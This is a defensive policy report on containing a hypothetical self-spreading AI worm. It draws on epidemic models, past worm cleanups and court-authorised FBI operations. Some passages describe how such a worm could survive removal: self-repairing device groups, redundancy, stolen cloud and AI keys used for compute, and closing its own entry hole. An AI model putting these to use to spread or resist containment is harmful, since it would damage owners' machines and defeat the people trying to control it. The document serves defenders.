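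This is an illustration, and nobody has tried it against a real network. If the worm's speed depends on how many models are working, removing 10% of the devices would cut the spread rate per remaining device by about 77%. That is more than the 57% cut defenders need if they remove 10% of devices a day, so ordinary cleaning would be enough to shrink the network for a while.

The effect would last only until the broken groups repaired themselves. If the worm kept each piece of the model on two devices, 86% of the groups would survive the same removal, but it could run only half as many models from the start. It would sacrifice less capacity by letting devices from broken groups form new ones. If they could do this quickly, the worm would lose only about 10% of its models when 10% of the devices were removed.

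Any worm that lasted long on household devices would probably need a way to replace the ones it lost. If each device had a 1% chance of going offline for good on a given day, a group that needed all 15 of its devices and had no spares would last about a week on average, even if nobody was trying to stop it. A network that has lasted for months can therefore probably repair itself. Defenders would gain most by removing many devices at once, or by combining removal with blocking the traffic that the remaining devices use to find one another.

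### How well the model fits real outbreaks

The equation described Slammer's early growth very well, until the worm's own traffic used up the available bandwidth. It also matched the first half of Code Red's outbreak but was less reliable after that. Staniford and colleagues concluded from their fitted curve that the worm had found most of the vulnerable servers by about 19:00 UTC on 19 July, but Zou and colleagues calculated that it had infected only about 60% of those online.

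A fuller model includes two things that the simple equation omits. People were patching, filtering and disconnecting machines while the worm spread, and the worm's traffic was overloading some routers and slowing its own attacks. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, also observed that many infected machines stopped attacking during the day, after somebody patched, rebooted or filtered them. The fuller model explains why the number of attacks fell in the last few hours before the worm's built-in stopping time, which a model with a constant spread rate and no removals cannot explain. Defenders can use the simple equation at the start of an outbreak to estimate how long they have, but it is not a reliable way to predict the final number of infected machines.

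The only detailed growth curve for an AI worm fits the equation less well. In the 33-machine network built by Guan and colleagues, the worm took about five days to reach half the machines. If growth from a single infected machine had followed the equation, the doubling time would have been about one day. Instead, the worm infected about three machines a day at a roughly constant rate, then slowed as only the machines that were difficult to infect remained.

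Growth is linear when having more copies does not raise the rate of successful attacks. The first version of Code Red spread this way because a programming error made its copies on different machines work through the same lists of addresses. The shared pool of processors in the AI-worm experiment may have had the same effect, because capturing more machines added no computing power. The small size of the network may also have contributed.

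If a worm infects three machines a day regardless of how many it already holds, a crew that can clean four a day will eventually catch up, provided the machines stay clean. If the worm grows exponentially, the same crew would soon fall behind. A worm that ran its model on captured machines would gain computing power as it spread, so defenders should plan for exponential growth unless they can see that the worm depends on a fixed supply of computing power.

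Real networks are also uneven, whereas the equation assumes that every infected machine can attack every other equally easily. In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted epidemic models to networks where each computer had contact with only a few others, as when people exchanged disks. Zou and colleagues, who describe this work, thought it no longer applied to worms like Code Red, which could reach any address on the internet directly. It does apply inside a company that has divided its network into segments. A worm there may quickly run out of clean machines to infect in one segment, and then spread slowly until it finds a way into the next.

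Uneven connections between machines can also help the worm. Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani showed in 2001 that in very large networks with a few extremely well-connected hubs, an infection can persist even if it spreads only weakly. Suppose that 99 of every 100 machines have five connections each and the other has 500. The average is about ten, but a worm that follows a random connection reaches a machine with about 250 connections on average, because about half of all connections lead to a hub. In a company, the hub might be a server that manages everyone's passwords or distributes software updates. If the company cleans its average machine within four days but takes two weeks to clean that server, the worm may keep spreading.

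## Cleaning and rebuilding machines one at a time

Isolating an infected machine stops it from attacking others, but somebody still has to clean it before its owner can safely use it again. A trained team can reliably clean one machine if it takes the steps in the right order, but cleaning a whole population of machines is much harder. Owners took weeks to patch against Code Red and years to remove Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008. If an AI worm doubled every three days, defenders would have an average of 4.3 days to clean each machine.

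### The procedure

The current general guide is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from NIST, the US standards institute. It replaced a 2012 version and gives recommendations rather than a fixed sequence. For an example of detailed steps, it refers readers to the *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Both documents cover intrusions in general, so applying them to an AI worm takes some inference.

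The team first has to find every infected machine, including those that have not raised an alarm. NIST warns that if the search is superficial, the incident may continue indefinitely on machines nobody is monitoring. CISA suggests looking for office computers that connect directly to one another, accounts that appear where they shouldn't, and regular signals from machines that should have no internet access. It considers such patterns more useful than lists of malicious addresses, which go out of date when attackers change their equipment. Lists of known attack code would go out of date even faster against an AI worm that writes new code for each target. The team should also rule out innocent explanations for suspicious patterns, such as an administrator installing updates remotely.

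If different teams look after different kinds of machine, somebody has to track the total number of infections. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two classes of AI agent. An infection would die out within either class alone, but the classes keep infecting each other, so the total grows by about 9% with each round of infections. Similarly, a worm could survive by moving between a company's laptops and its servers even if it could not sustain itself on either alone.

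The next step is to isolate the machines, all at once if possible, and leave them switched on. If technicians start cleaning before this, copies on neighbouring machines can attack a machine again while it is being cleaned. NIST suggests that security software could automatically move infected machines to a separate repair network. Responders dealing with a human intruder sometimes hold back to watch what the intruder does, and CISA advises them to avoid alerting the intruder, for example by phoning the users of infected machines instead of emailing them. A worm, however, can keep spreading while responders watch. If infections double every three days, waiting two days leaves about 60% more infected machines.

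Before erasing anything, the team should copy the memory and disk of at least some infected machines. Powering off a machine clears its memory, and rebuilding it erases its disk. Without these copies, the team may never learn how the worm got in or which passwords it could read, and will have to guess what to fix. NIST notes that most malware incidents do not lead to a prosecution, so formal procedures for handling evidence are often unnecessary. A team with a thousand infected machines will only be able to copy a sample. Sampling is riskier with an AI worm, because its copies may have entered similar machines by different routes.

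The team then replaces every password and key that the worm could have read, because rebuilding a machine removes the worm's files but does not stop stolen passwords from working. Guan and colleagues found that their worm's password attacks depended on passwords it had collected, typically from other machines on the network. Staff should make the changes from a clean computer, since a copy of the worm could record a new password typed on an infected one. They also have to delete any access keys the worm has added, because those keep working after a password change. Keys to cloud and AI services need replacing too. Guan and colleagues deliberately kept their worm from using such keys, but they expect a future worm could use them to get more computing power. The worm could then keep running in a company's cloud account even after every machine in its offices had been cleaned.

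Technicians should rebuild the machines only then. NIST advises checking backups for signs of infection before restoring from them, since a backup made after the break-in may contain the worm. In the worst cases, where a highly sophisticated attacker's methods are not fully known, technicians may have to replace the hardware. Matsuoka points out that an attacker with the right credentials can also damage the backups or reinfect rebuilt machines. The accounts that control backups should therefore be separate from the ones staff use every day.

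Technicians should patch the rebuilt machine and correct its settings before they reconnect it. If they connect it to the internet to download the patches, the worm may reinfect it before they finish. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied Mirai, malware that takes over cameras, routers and similar devices. When they cleaned real vulnerable devices in a laboratory without fixing the weakness, Mirai reinfected them within minutes. Technicians can avoid this by supplying patches over the isolated repair network.

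The last step is to watch the machine after it goes back into service. A reinfection suggests that the team missed a way in or a stolen password, so it should check other machines it has cleaned the same way. A machine that stays clean is only weak evidence about the rest of the network, which is much harder to prove clean.

NIST also advises against handling incidents in the order they arrive. With an AI worm, the machines to clean first are usually those with large graphics processors and the servers that manage everyone's passwords.

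### How fast owners patch and clean

Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, tracked whether owners patched their servers after the July 2001 outbreak. Every day from 24 July to 28 August, they picked 10,000 of the infected addresses at random and checked whether each server had the patch. In the last week of July, the patched share rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day, although the worm was national news and experts had predicted its return on 1 August. By then, 32% of the servers that answered had the patch. The share doubled to 64% only after the worm started spreading again.

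Staniford and colleagues inferred from the worm's slower spread in August that owners had fixed more than half the servers by then. This may be compatible with the survey's finding, because servers that owners had switched off or put behind a filter would neither spread the worm nor respond to the survey.

Patching speed also varied widely between countries. By 14 August, about 66% of the British servers in the survey and 60% of the American ones had the patch, compared with 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. The worm attacked addresses worldwide, so unpatched servers in one country still threatened every other. Moore, Shannon and Brown blamed the gap partly on poor communication of warnings to non-English-speaking countries, which is easier to fix than a shortage of technicians.

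The Conficker worm provides the best long-term record of cleaning. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then, its creators had added ways to spread through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords. The worm also switched off Windows updates and blocked access to security websites, so many infected machines could not receive the tools to remove it.

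Early in 2009, defenders took control of most of the domain names that Conficker used to receive instructions, and its creators later abandoned it. After that, the number of infected machines depended mainly on how quickly people cleaned or replaced them. In April 2010, well over six million machines were still infected, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker*. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the decline in 62 countries until September 2014, using records of infected machines' attempts to make contact. Once the numbers had peaked, typically around the end of 2010, they fell by 37% a year in the median country. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

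At 37% a year, cleaning 99% of the machines takes almost ten years. That is about 0.13% a day, while a worm that doubled every three days would require 23% a day. The comparison is a little unfair because Conficker no longer did anything, so owners had little reason to hurry. They would probably act faster if their machines stopped working. But an AI worm that ran quietly on a television box might give the box's owner no more reason to act than Conficker did.

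Several governments and industry groups tried to speed up cleanup. In Germany, for example, a national centre identified infected customers, informed them through their internet providers and offered free cleaning tools and a call centre. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had comparable programmes, and Finland had run one since 2005. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in these countries than elsewhere. If the programmes had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed one would still arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.54).

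So few countries ran programmes that the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. Staff in Germany also said that much of the country's response to Conficker had come before the centre opened in 2010. A large effect should still have been visible. The programmes worked with consumer internet providers, whose networks held most of the infected machines, and participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed reports of Conficker infections to providers, so neither the choice of providers nor a lack of reports explains why no large effect appeared. The providers may have decided that cleaning up a disabled worm was not worth the expense.

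That would have been a mistake, because a machine that still had Conficker was open to other infections. Asghari and colleagues compared the internet addresses of Conficker machines with those of machines in GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, and found that 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. A stricter day-by-day comparison gave 6%, still far more than they would expect by chance. Defenders who disable an AI worm without cleaning its hosts would similarly leave behind machines that the next one could easily infect.

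### Restricting the connections of infected homes

Customers acted faster when their provider restricted their internet connection. Çetin and colleagues worked with a European provider with several million customers that received daily reports of Mirai infections. When a home appeared in a report, the provider could limit its connection to 41 approved sites, including ones for cleaning tools, webmail and online banking. Customers who tried to open any other page saw a notice explaining the infection and how to remove it. They could restore their own connection by filling in a form about what they had done, but they lost this option if they needed it repeatedly within a month.

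Starting in November 2017, Çetin and colleagues randomly assigned 123 infected customers to the restricted connection, an email with the same advice, or no notice for 14 days. They also had data on customers the provider had restricted earlier that year, and on two of its other networks, where nobody received a notice.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
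| Restricted connection (randomised) | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only (randomised) | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice (randomised) | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Restricted connection with older instructions (earlier in 2017) | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Cheaper consumer brand, no notice | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business network, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Email made no detectable difference, but the restriction did, although the groups were small. After two weeks, about 37 of 40 restricted customers were clean, compared with about 32 of 43 who heard nothing. The restricted customers got rid of the infection faster, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036). The earlier group's similar results make this result more believable.

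The high success rate without any notice is harder to apply to an AI worm. Mirai is stored only in a device's memory, so restarting the device removes it, and about 37% of the infections in the no-notice group disappeared within an hour. Businesses may have done worst because they tend to leave their equipment running. An AI worm that saved its program and weights to a device's storage could survive a restart, and far fewer infections would then clear up by themselves.

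Of the 97 customers restricted earlier in 2017, only five showed signs of Mirai again over the following five months, although the laboratory devices had caught it within minutes. Restarting alone doesn't explain this difference, and Çetin and colleagues found no explanation that satisfied them. Customers didn't avoid reinfection by understanding the problem well, since many ran antivirus software on their PC to deal with an infected camera or router. Household devices may be reinfected more slowly than laboratory tests suggest, but it would be unwise to count on this with a worm that could look for a second way in.

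Against an AI worm, the restriction may help more than the cleaning it encourages. A device that can reach only 41 approved sites can't attack strangers' machines or share a model with devices in other homes, even if its owner does nothing for a month. It therefore counts as removed from the outbreak as soon as the provider restricts it.

The provider still has to know which homes are infected. On a typical day, the reports it used covered only about a tenth of the infected customers that Çetin and colleagues found by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses. Providers also have weak incentives to do the work. Noroozian agrees in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* that quarantining customers works, but adds that it is costly. Even this provider's quarantine system sometimes filled up, and the provider then sent emails instead.

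### How many machines technicians can repair

Organisations have more control over their own machines than providers have over their customers', and can rebuild them quickly in an emergency. NotPetya hit the shipping company Maersk in June 2017. Jim Hagemann Snabe, then its chairman, said in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, a job that would normally take six months. By the formula for removal rates, a crew working at that rate, about 4,900 machines a day, could hold back a worm that doubled every three days as long as fewer than about 21,000 machines were infected.

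Few organisations could rebuild 4,900 machines a day, as Maersk did. Maersk had also disconnected its network, an advantage that defenders against a live worm may not have, so the worm could not reinfect machines as fast as technicians rebuilt them. Otherwise, some of those 4,900 would have been machines the technicians had already rebuilt.

Maersk also nearly lost the data it needed to rebuild its network. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that about 150 of the company's servers held the records of who could log in to what. The servers backed up their data to one another, but NotPetya wiped almost all of them at once. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline. NIST now gives restoring the main login system as an example of a procedure that organisations should write down in advance.

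The largest test of hands-on repair came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed the Windows machines that installed it. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed every time they started, before they could receive a correction. Somebody had to start each of those machines in a special Windows mode and delete one file. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key.

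Six days later, CrowdStrike said more than 97% of the Windows machines running its software were back online. That figure seems to include machines that never crashed, so technicians had probably repaired a smaller share of those that did. Even so, the recovery shows that technicians at thousands of organisations can repair millions of machines within about a week if they all work at once.

Cleaning up after an AI worm would be slower than recovering from the CrowdStrike crash. That crash was obvious, every machine had the same fault, and the repair took minutes once a technician had access. Nothing was attacking the repaired machines. With a worm, technicians would also have to find the infected machines, replace passwords and check for other ways the worm could get in. If each machine took two hours instead of ten minutes, the same people could repair only a twelfth as many a day.

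The incident also shows the danger of patching in a hurry. CrowdStrike's customers had let it change all their machines at once so that it could respond quickly to new threats, and one untested combination of data crashed them. If the company had sent the update to 1% of the machines first and stopped when they crashed, roughly 85,000 would have failed. Delaying a patch a few hours for such a trial makes little difference against a worm that takes days to double, but the patch would have come too late for Slammer, which reached nearly every vulnerable machine within minutes.

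### Patching against a worm that adapts

No single patch would end an outbreak of an AI worm, and the results of Guan and colleagues suggest that even a full set of patches would fall well short. Their test network contained both catalogued software flaws, which vendors issue patches for, and general weaknesses such as default passwords and badly protected web pages. Counting every machine equally, the worm took control in 52% of attempts against catalogued flaws and 55% against general weaknesses. Installing every available patch would therefore have left a large share of the network open.

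The copies also share the passwords they steal, so one taken from a laptop on Monday could let another copy into a server on Friday, even after technicians had rebuilt the laptop. Changing passwords machine by machine leaves the worm with other stolen passwords that still work. The organisation has to change all the exposed passwords together once it has isolated the infected machines, and do so again if it later finds another infected machine.

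There is good evidence that defenders can use AI to find the same weaknesses. Guan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Justin Lin and colleagues in which ARTEMIS, a system of cooperating AI agents, outperformed nine of ten professional security testers on a real organisation's network. Guan and colleagues also suggest adapting their own worm to find and patch weaknesses before an attacker arrives. A defender's version would have an easier task than the worm because the owner could give it the passwords, the list of machines and the source code.

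AI can write patches too. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them. Those systems are now more than a year old, so current ones can probably do better.

Guan and colleagues say that finding weaknesses is not enough unless organisations can act on them quickly. They call for automatic checks that patches work and forecasts of when patches will be ready. Defenders' patches must also fail far less often than the worm's attacks. A failed attack barely slows the worm, but a patch that crashed one machine in fifty would cause a serious outage at a hospital.

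AI should therefore help most before an outbreak, when there is time to test the fixes. It should also help more in organisations that can patch all their machines centrally. During an outbreak it could shorten the search for weaknesses and the work on each machine, but it would not make owners respond to a warning. Slow owners were the main cause of delay after Code Red and Conficker. AI helps least with cheap television boxes. Even if it wrote a perfect patch for one, the manufacturer might never distribute it, and the owner probably wouldn't know how to install it.

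## Cleaning other people's machines remotely

When owners don't clean their machines, police or security companies can sometimes do it for them over the internet. Since 2021 the FBI has done this several times under court orders, usually on hundreds or thousands of machines at a time, and has reported no harm to the machines' normal functions. But most of these operations sent commands through the attackers' own malware, which may not be possible with a self-contained AI worm. Programs that spread by themselves to clean machines have a much worse record, and proposals to fight a rogue AI with other AI systems could have the same problems.

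### Why defenders act without the owner

There are often too many owners to reach. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that the operators of four botnets, including Kimwolf, had infected more than three million devices worldwide by March 2026. Many of these were routers and webcams.

Even businesses that have been warned may not act. In early 2021, hackers broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells, small scripts that let them send commands to a server later. Microsoft disclosed the attacks on 2 March, and the FBI and CISA then ran a campaign to warn owners. Owners removed the web shells from thousands of servers, but hundreds remained at the end of the month. In an affidavit released with the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), an FBI agent predicted that most of the remaining owners would probably never remove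 them. Each web shell had its own file name and location, which made it hard to find, and some owners lacked the technical skill to remove it.

The argument for overriding such owners is that an infected machine harms other people. It is stronger for a worm than for a web shell, because every machine a worm infects can attack others.

### Court-authorised operations in the United States

The FBI relies on a rule of criminal procedure in force since December 2016. It lets one judge authorise agents to search computers remotely and seize or copy data from them if hackers have damaged computers in at least five of the country's 94 judicial districts. The FBI treats the malware as evidence, so agents can copy it and then delete the original.

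To clean the Exchange servers, FBI agents used the attackers' passwords to connect to each web shell, copied it, and sent a command that made the server delete it. They had already tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert. The warrant gave them two weeks and did not let them copy anything else or change how the servers worked. It let them wait up to 30 days before telling owners, because the attackers could have altered the web shells if they had heard of the plan.

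On 13 April, the Justice Department (2021) announced that the FBI had removed hundreds of web shells. It warned owners that agents had not patched the flaw or looked for other malware. Deleting the web shells also would not undo what attackers might already have done. In a notice to companies, the FBI (2021) explained that attackers could have used an Exchange server to steal passwords, add accounts and move to other systems.

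The operation came 42 days after Microsoft's disclosure, partly because the authorities first gave owners a chance to act. In that time, a worm that doubled every three days would spread from one machine to about 16,000. Against such a worm, the authorities would have to start preparing a remote clean-up at once, while still warning owners.

Police took a different approach to Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to install other malware. After police in several countries seized its servers in January 2021, German police replaced the next Emotet update on those servers with their own file. Infected machines regularly contacted the servers and downloaded the file automatically. It changed the malware's encryption keys and server list so that the machines connected to police servers instead of the criminals'.

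This method only reaches machines that are switched on and try to make contact. In the Justice Department's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), an FBI agent wrote that about 2,000 of the more than 45,000 American machines investigators had identified received the file in three and a half weeks. German police later put the worldwide figure at more than 50,000 systems, according to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* put the number of infected machines at about 1.6 million. Both comparisons suggest that the file reached less than 5% of the machines. The true share was probably higher, because investigators counted internet addresses over more than nine months, and one machine can use several addresses in that time.

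The police file also contained a timer that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April. Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analysed the file for the security company Malwarebytes, thought the police might have chosen the delay to give administrators time to investigate and look for other infections. The uninstaller deleted the entries that started Emotet but failed to move the program file, so an inactive copy probably stayed on many machines. It did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

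The FBI has since concentrated on routers. In December 2023, it cleaned hundreds of Cisco and NetGear routers in the KV botnet, which Chinese state hackers used to hide the origin of their attacks. Most of the routers were so old that their manufacturers no longer issued patches. Agents deleted the malware and blocked the routers from communicating with the devices that controlled the botnet. But a restart would remove this protection and leave the router vulnerable again, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. In January 2024, the FBI cleaned hundreds of Ubiquiti routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over. The Justice Department said agents had also changed the firewall rules to block remote management until owners could secure their routers.

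The case closest to a worm was PlugX, a spying program that Chinese hackers had used for years. One version copied itself to USB sticks and from there to other computers. Its operators had abandoned the server that controlled it, and the French security company Sekoia bought the server's internet address for $7 in 2023. Sekoia then found that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. French police and the FBI used this command, and in January 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers. The American operation took nine warrants over roughly five months. The command did not clean the USB sticks, so somebody could reinfect a computer by plugging in an infected stick.

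The FBI went further in April 2026 with Operation Masquerade, which targeted TP-Link routers in more than 23 American states. Russian military intelligence had changed the settings that routers use to look up websites to send selected victims to fake login pages. The Justice Department said agents had reset these settings and closed the attackers' original way in. Owners could reverse the changes, and the FBI had tested them on the affected models. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* put the number of routers in the thousands. "Patched" is slightly misleading because the Justice Department described changes to settings and urged owners to install the latest software themselves.

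Defenders sometimes disrupt a botnet without accessing the infected machines. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* announced one such operation around 1 September 2026. Defenders diverted the Sality botnet's traffic to their own servers, then worked with internet providers to notify the machines' owners, who still had to remove the malware.

### How attackers came back

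The KV botnet's operators noticed the clean-up almost immediately. A judge signed the first warrant on 6 December 2023, and by 8 December the operators were trying to retake their routers, according to *KV-botnet* by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen. The team saw the operators contact 3,045 devices in four days. Previously, they had infected an average of just over 100 a month.

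Black Lotus Labs gives a reinfection rate of 20.69%, which is the share of the 3,045 devices that contacted the attackers' server on more than one day in December. It does not measure how many of the routers the FBI had cleaned became infected again. The attempt to rebuild seems to have failed because Lumen also blocked traffic to the botnet's servers, including the backups. By the end of January, this part of the botnet appeared to be defunct.

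A related group of infected devices, called JDY, did recover. The FBI had apparently not targeted it, but it shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 while its operators were busy elsewhere. Black Lotus Labs' *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* reported that by June 2026 it had more than 1,500 again and had spread from two Cisco models to devices from several other manufacturers. It may have grown quickly at times. According to SC Media's *Dismantled Volt Typhoon botnet's restoration underway*, hackers broke into nearly 30% of the online routers of those two Cisco models in just over a month in 2024.

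Emotet returned in November 2021, almost ten months after police seized its servers. Its operators used TrickBot, another criminal botnet, to install a new version on machines that TrickBot still controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). Cisco Talos observed TrickBot's servers sending the commands. The uninstaller had removed the old Emotet but left other criminals' access to the machines in place.

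*China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) describes the American operations against Chinese botnets as one stage in a cycle of discovery, disruption and rebuilding. The operations can still be worthwhile, because a spy who has to rebuild a botnet loses time and access. Incomplete cleaning helps less against a worm. If defenders clean 90% of the machines without slowing the spread, a worm that doubles every three days will be back to its old size in about ten days.

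### Why an AI worm would be harder to clean remotely

The FBI reached the Exchange servers through the attackers' web shells. Police reached machines infected with Emotet and PlugX through servers that the malware contacted for instructions. An AI worm that plans its own attacks does not need to take instructions from anyone, so defenders might have to break into each machine themselves. The worm may also have closed the security hole it came in through, as Conficker did with the Windows flaw it used.

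Testing would also be harder. The FBI could test one command against identical software or a few models of router, but copies of an AI worm may install themselves differently on each machine. The copies would probably still share the model's weights, and a file of several gigabytes is easy to recognise. Defenders could remotely delete only that file, which would stop the machine from running the model. But some people use the same open-weight model legitimately, so defenders would also need evidence that the machine was infected.

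A warrant for remote cleaning might also be harder to get if the AI escaped by accident. The American rule applies to criminal investigations, and the Exchange and Emotet warrants cited an offence that requires a person to have caused damage intentionally. After an accidental escape, prosecutors might have no such person to investigate. This might not matter in the first weeks, when a judge could reasonably believe that somebody had released the worm. But a government that wants to use remote cleaning against an escaped AI should settle beforehand whether the law allows it.

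### Programs that spread in order to clean

A defender who cannot send commands to the infected machines from outside could release a second worm to find and remove the first. People have tried this several times, without the machine owners' permission, and the results over two decades have been mostly discouraging.

Welchia appeared in August 2003, a week after a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows. Welchia entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004. But Welchia searched for new machines by sending test messages to so many addresses that the traffic overloaded networks, and many administrators had to treat it as a second outbreak. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine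 Corps, and infected cash machines at two banks.

Hajime, which researchers discovered in October 2016, was gentler. It entered household devices through default passwords, as Mirai did, and then blocked several of the connections that Mirai used. It carried no attack code, and its author left a message claiming to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". The security company Kaspersky counted almost 300,000 infected devices in April 2017. However, Hajime stayed only in memory, so restarting a device removed the protection and left the default password in place. Its author could also have sent new code to every infected device at any time, and the owners had no say in this.

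BrickerBot destroyed vulnerable devices by overwriting their storage, so that botnets could not use them. The security company Radware found it in March 2017. Its anonymous author called the project "Internet Chemotherapy" and claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices by the end of that year, a number nobody has confirmed. The author also claimed responsibility for an outage at Sierra Tel, a small Californian internet provider, which had to repair or replace customers' modems. Destroying a modem stops it from spreading a worm but may also leave its owner unable to make emergency calls.

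These programs ran without the owners' consent or a court order and, as far as anyone knows, with little testing. A government could do better on all three, but it would find it harder to keep a self-spreading cleaner off machines its makers have never seen. The FBI could stop after the first few servers if something went wrong, whereas Welchia's author could not recall the copies already spreading.

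### Fighting AI with AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines ways to counter an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. It considers two kinds of AI program that could chase a rogue AI across the internet, as well as shutting down the internet and using nuclear electromagnetic pulses.

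The first kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up their computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. It would need to break into machines and to modify itself as conditions changed. Ideally it would also have a kill switch, but Vermeer regards this as optional, because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. A more capable AI might also learn to remove the vermin.

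Digital vermin could work well against a model split across household devices, because filling the memory of one television box would stop its whole group from running the model for a while. But it would also stop the owner from watching television, and doing the same to a hospital server could be dangerous. Using digital vermin would probably do more harm than good against a worm that people could contain by other means.

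The second kind, "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. It would have to be good at breaking into machines, able to beat an opponent that adapts, and under human control. Vermeer doubts that one system could both beat such an opponent and stay under control, since the restrictions needed for control might make it too weak to win. But its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

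That advantage could matter a lot. Suppose a worm holds 10,000 machines and doubles every three days, while the hunter doubles every day. If the hunter started from one machine, it would need about 20 days to match the worm's numbers, and by then the worm would hold about a million machines. If it started from 1,000 machines, it would need about five days, and the worm would hold about 32,000. These figures ignore any machines the hunter cleaned in the meantime.

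A defender who already has 1,000 machines may not need a program that spreads. Agents running in the defender's own data centre could clean infected machines directly, and the defender could stop the agents by switching off those servers. The exception is machines that outsiders cannot reach because they are behind a company firewall or home router. The owner or internet provider is usually better placed to deal with those.

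Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but still calls them highly speculative. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly suggests in the August 2026 newsletter *Import AI 467* that people may need to release AI agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. He makes the suggestion after describing the worm built by Guan and colleagues, but doesn't propose a design. The comparison also leaves out consent, because white blood cells protect the body they belong to, while these agents would enter computers belonging to millions of different people. Immune systems also sometimes attack healthy tissue. Organisations could avoid most of these objections by running such agents only on their own networks.

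### When to act without consent

The FBI's record supports limited remote cleaning. Agents made small, tested changes with a judge's approval, and owners received notice afterwards if the FBI could find a way to contact them. Waiting for consent would have left the attackers with access to many of these machines. But most of the evidence on safety comes from the FBI itself, and owners who didn't know about a clean-up might not have connected a later fault with it.

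Even a cleanup command that disabled only one device in a thousand would disable 3,000 if it were sent to three million. Defenders should therefore start with a small group, as they would when releasing a patch, and leave out medical and industrial equipment unless its owner agrees.

Remote cleaning is harder when the machines are in other countries. The American warrants covered only machines in the United States. The FBI applied for one even when foreign police were distributing the Emotet file, in case a court considered the work a joint operation. Sekoia let each government decide whether to clean the PlugX machines in its country. This respects national law, but a worm could survive in countries that refused or never replied, and spread from there. If a government cleaned machines abroad without permission, the other country might mistake the operation for an attack.

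There is some reason to worry that each operation sets a precedent for a broader one. In 2021, the FBI deleted one kind of file from Exchange servers. By 2026, it was changing router settings to keep attackers out. In August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that brings private companies into operations against foreign criminal groups, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). The memorandum does not give companies a general right to hack back, according to *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Lawfare compares the arrangement to defence contracting. The memorandum may not cover an AI worm that no criminal group controls.

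The memorandum leaves open who pays if an approved operation damages a third party's system, a question raised in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*. Companies could also hit the wrong target. In eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*, Nick Carr of Microsoft warns that people are often wrong about who was behind an attack, and the consultant Pareekh Jain notes that criminals hide inside real companies' networks. A worm would make this last problem worse, because nearly every machine it attacks from belongs to a victim.

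Restricting an infected home's internet connection is usually the better first step, because the provider can reverse it and nobody has to alter the device. Remote cleaning makes more sense where disconnection would be dangerous, or where defenders have a simple command they know works. A self-spreading cleaner would be justified only if the outbreak were catastrophic and if slower, more controllable measures had failed.

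To prepare for remote cleaning, governments could draft warrants before an outbreak, agree with other countries on who may clean what, and test commands on the most common devices. Vermeer also concludes that countries should coordinate in advance. The KV operation suggests that agents can act within about two days of a judge's signature. That would be fast enough for a worm that doubles every three days if most of the other work were already done.

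## Taking down the servers and services the network depends on

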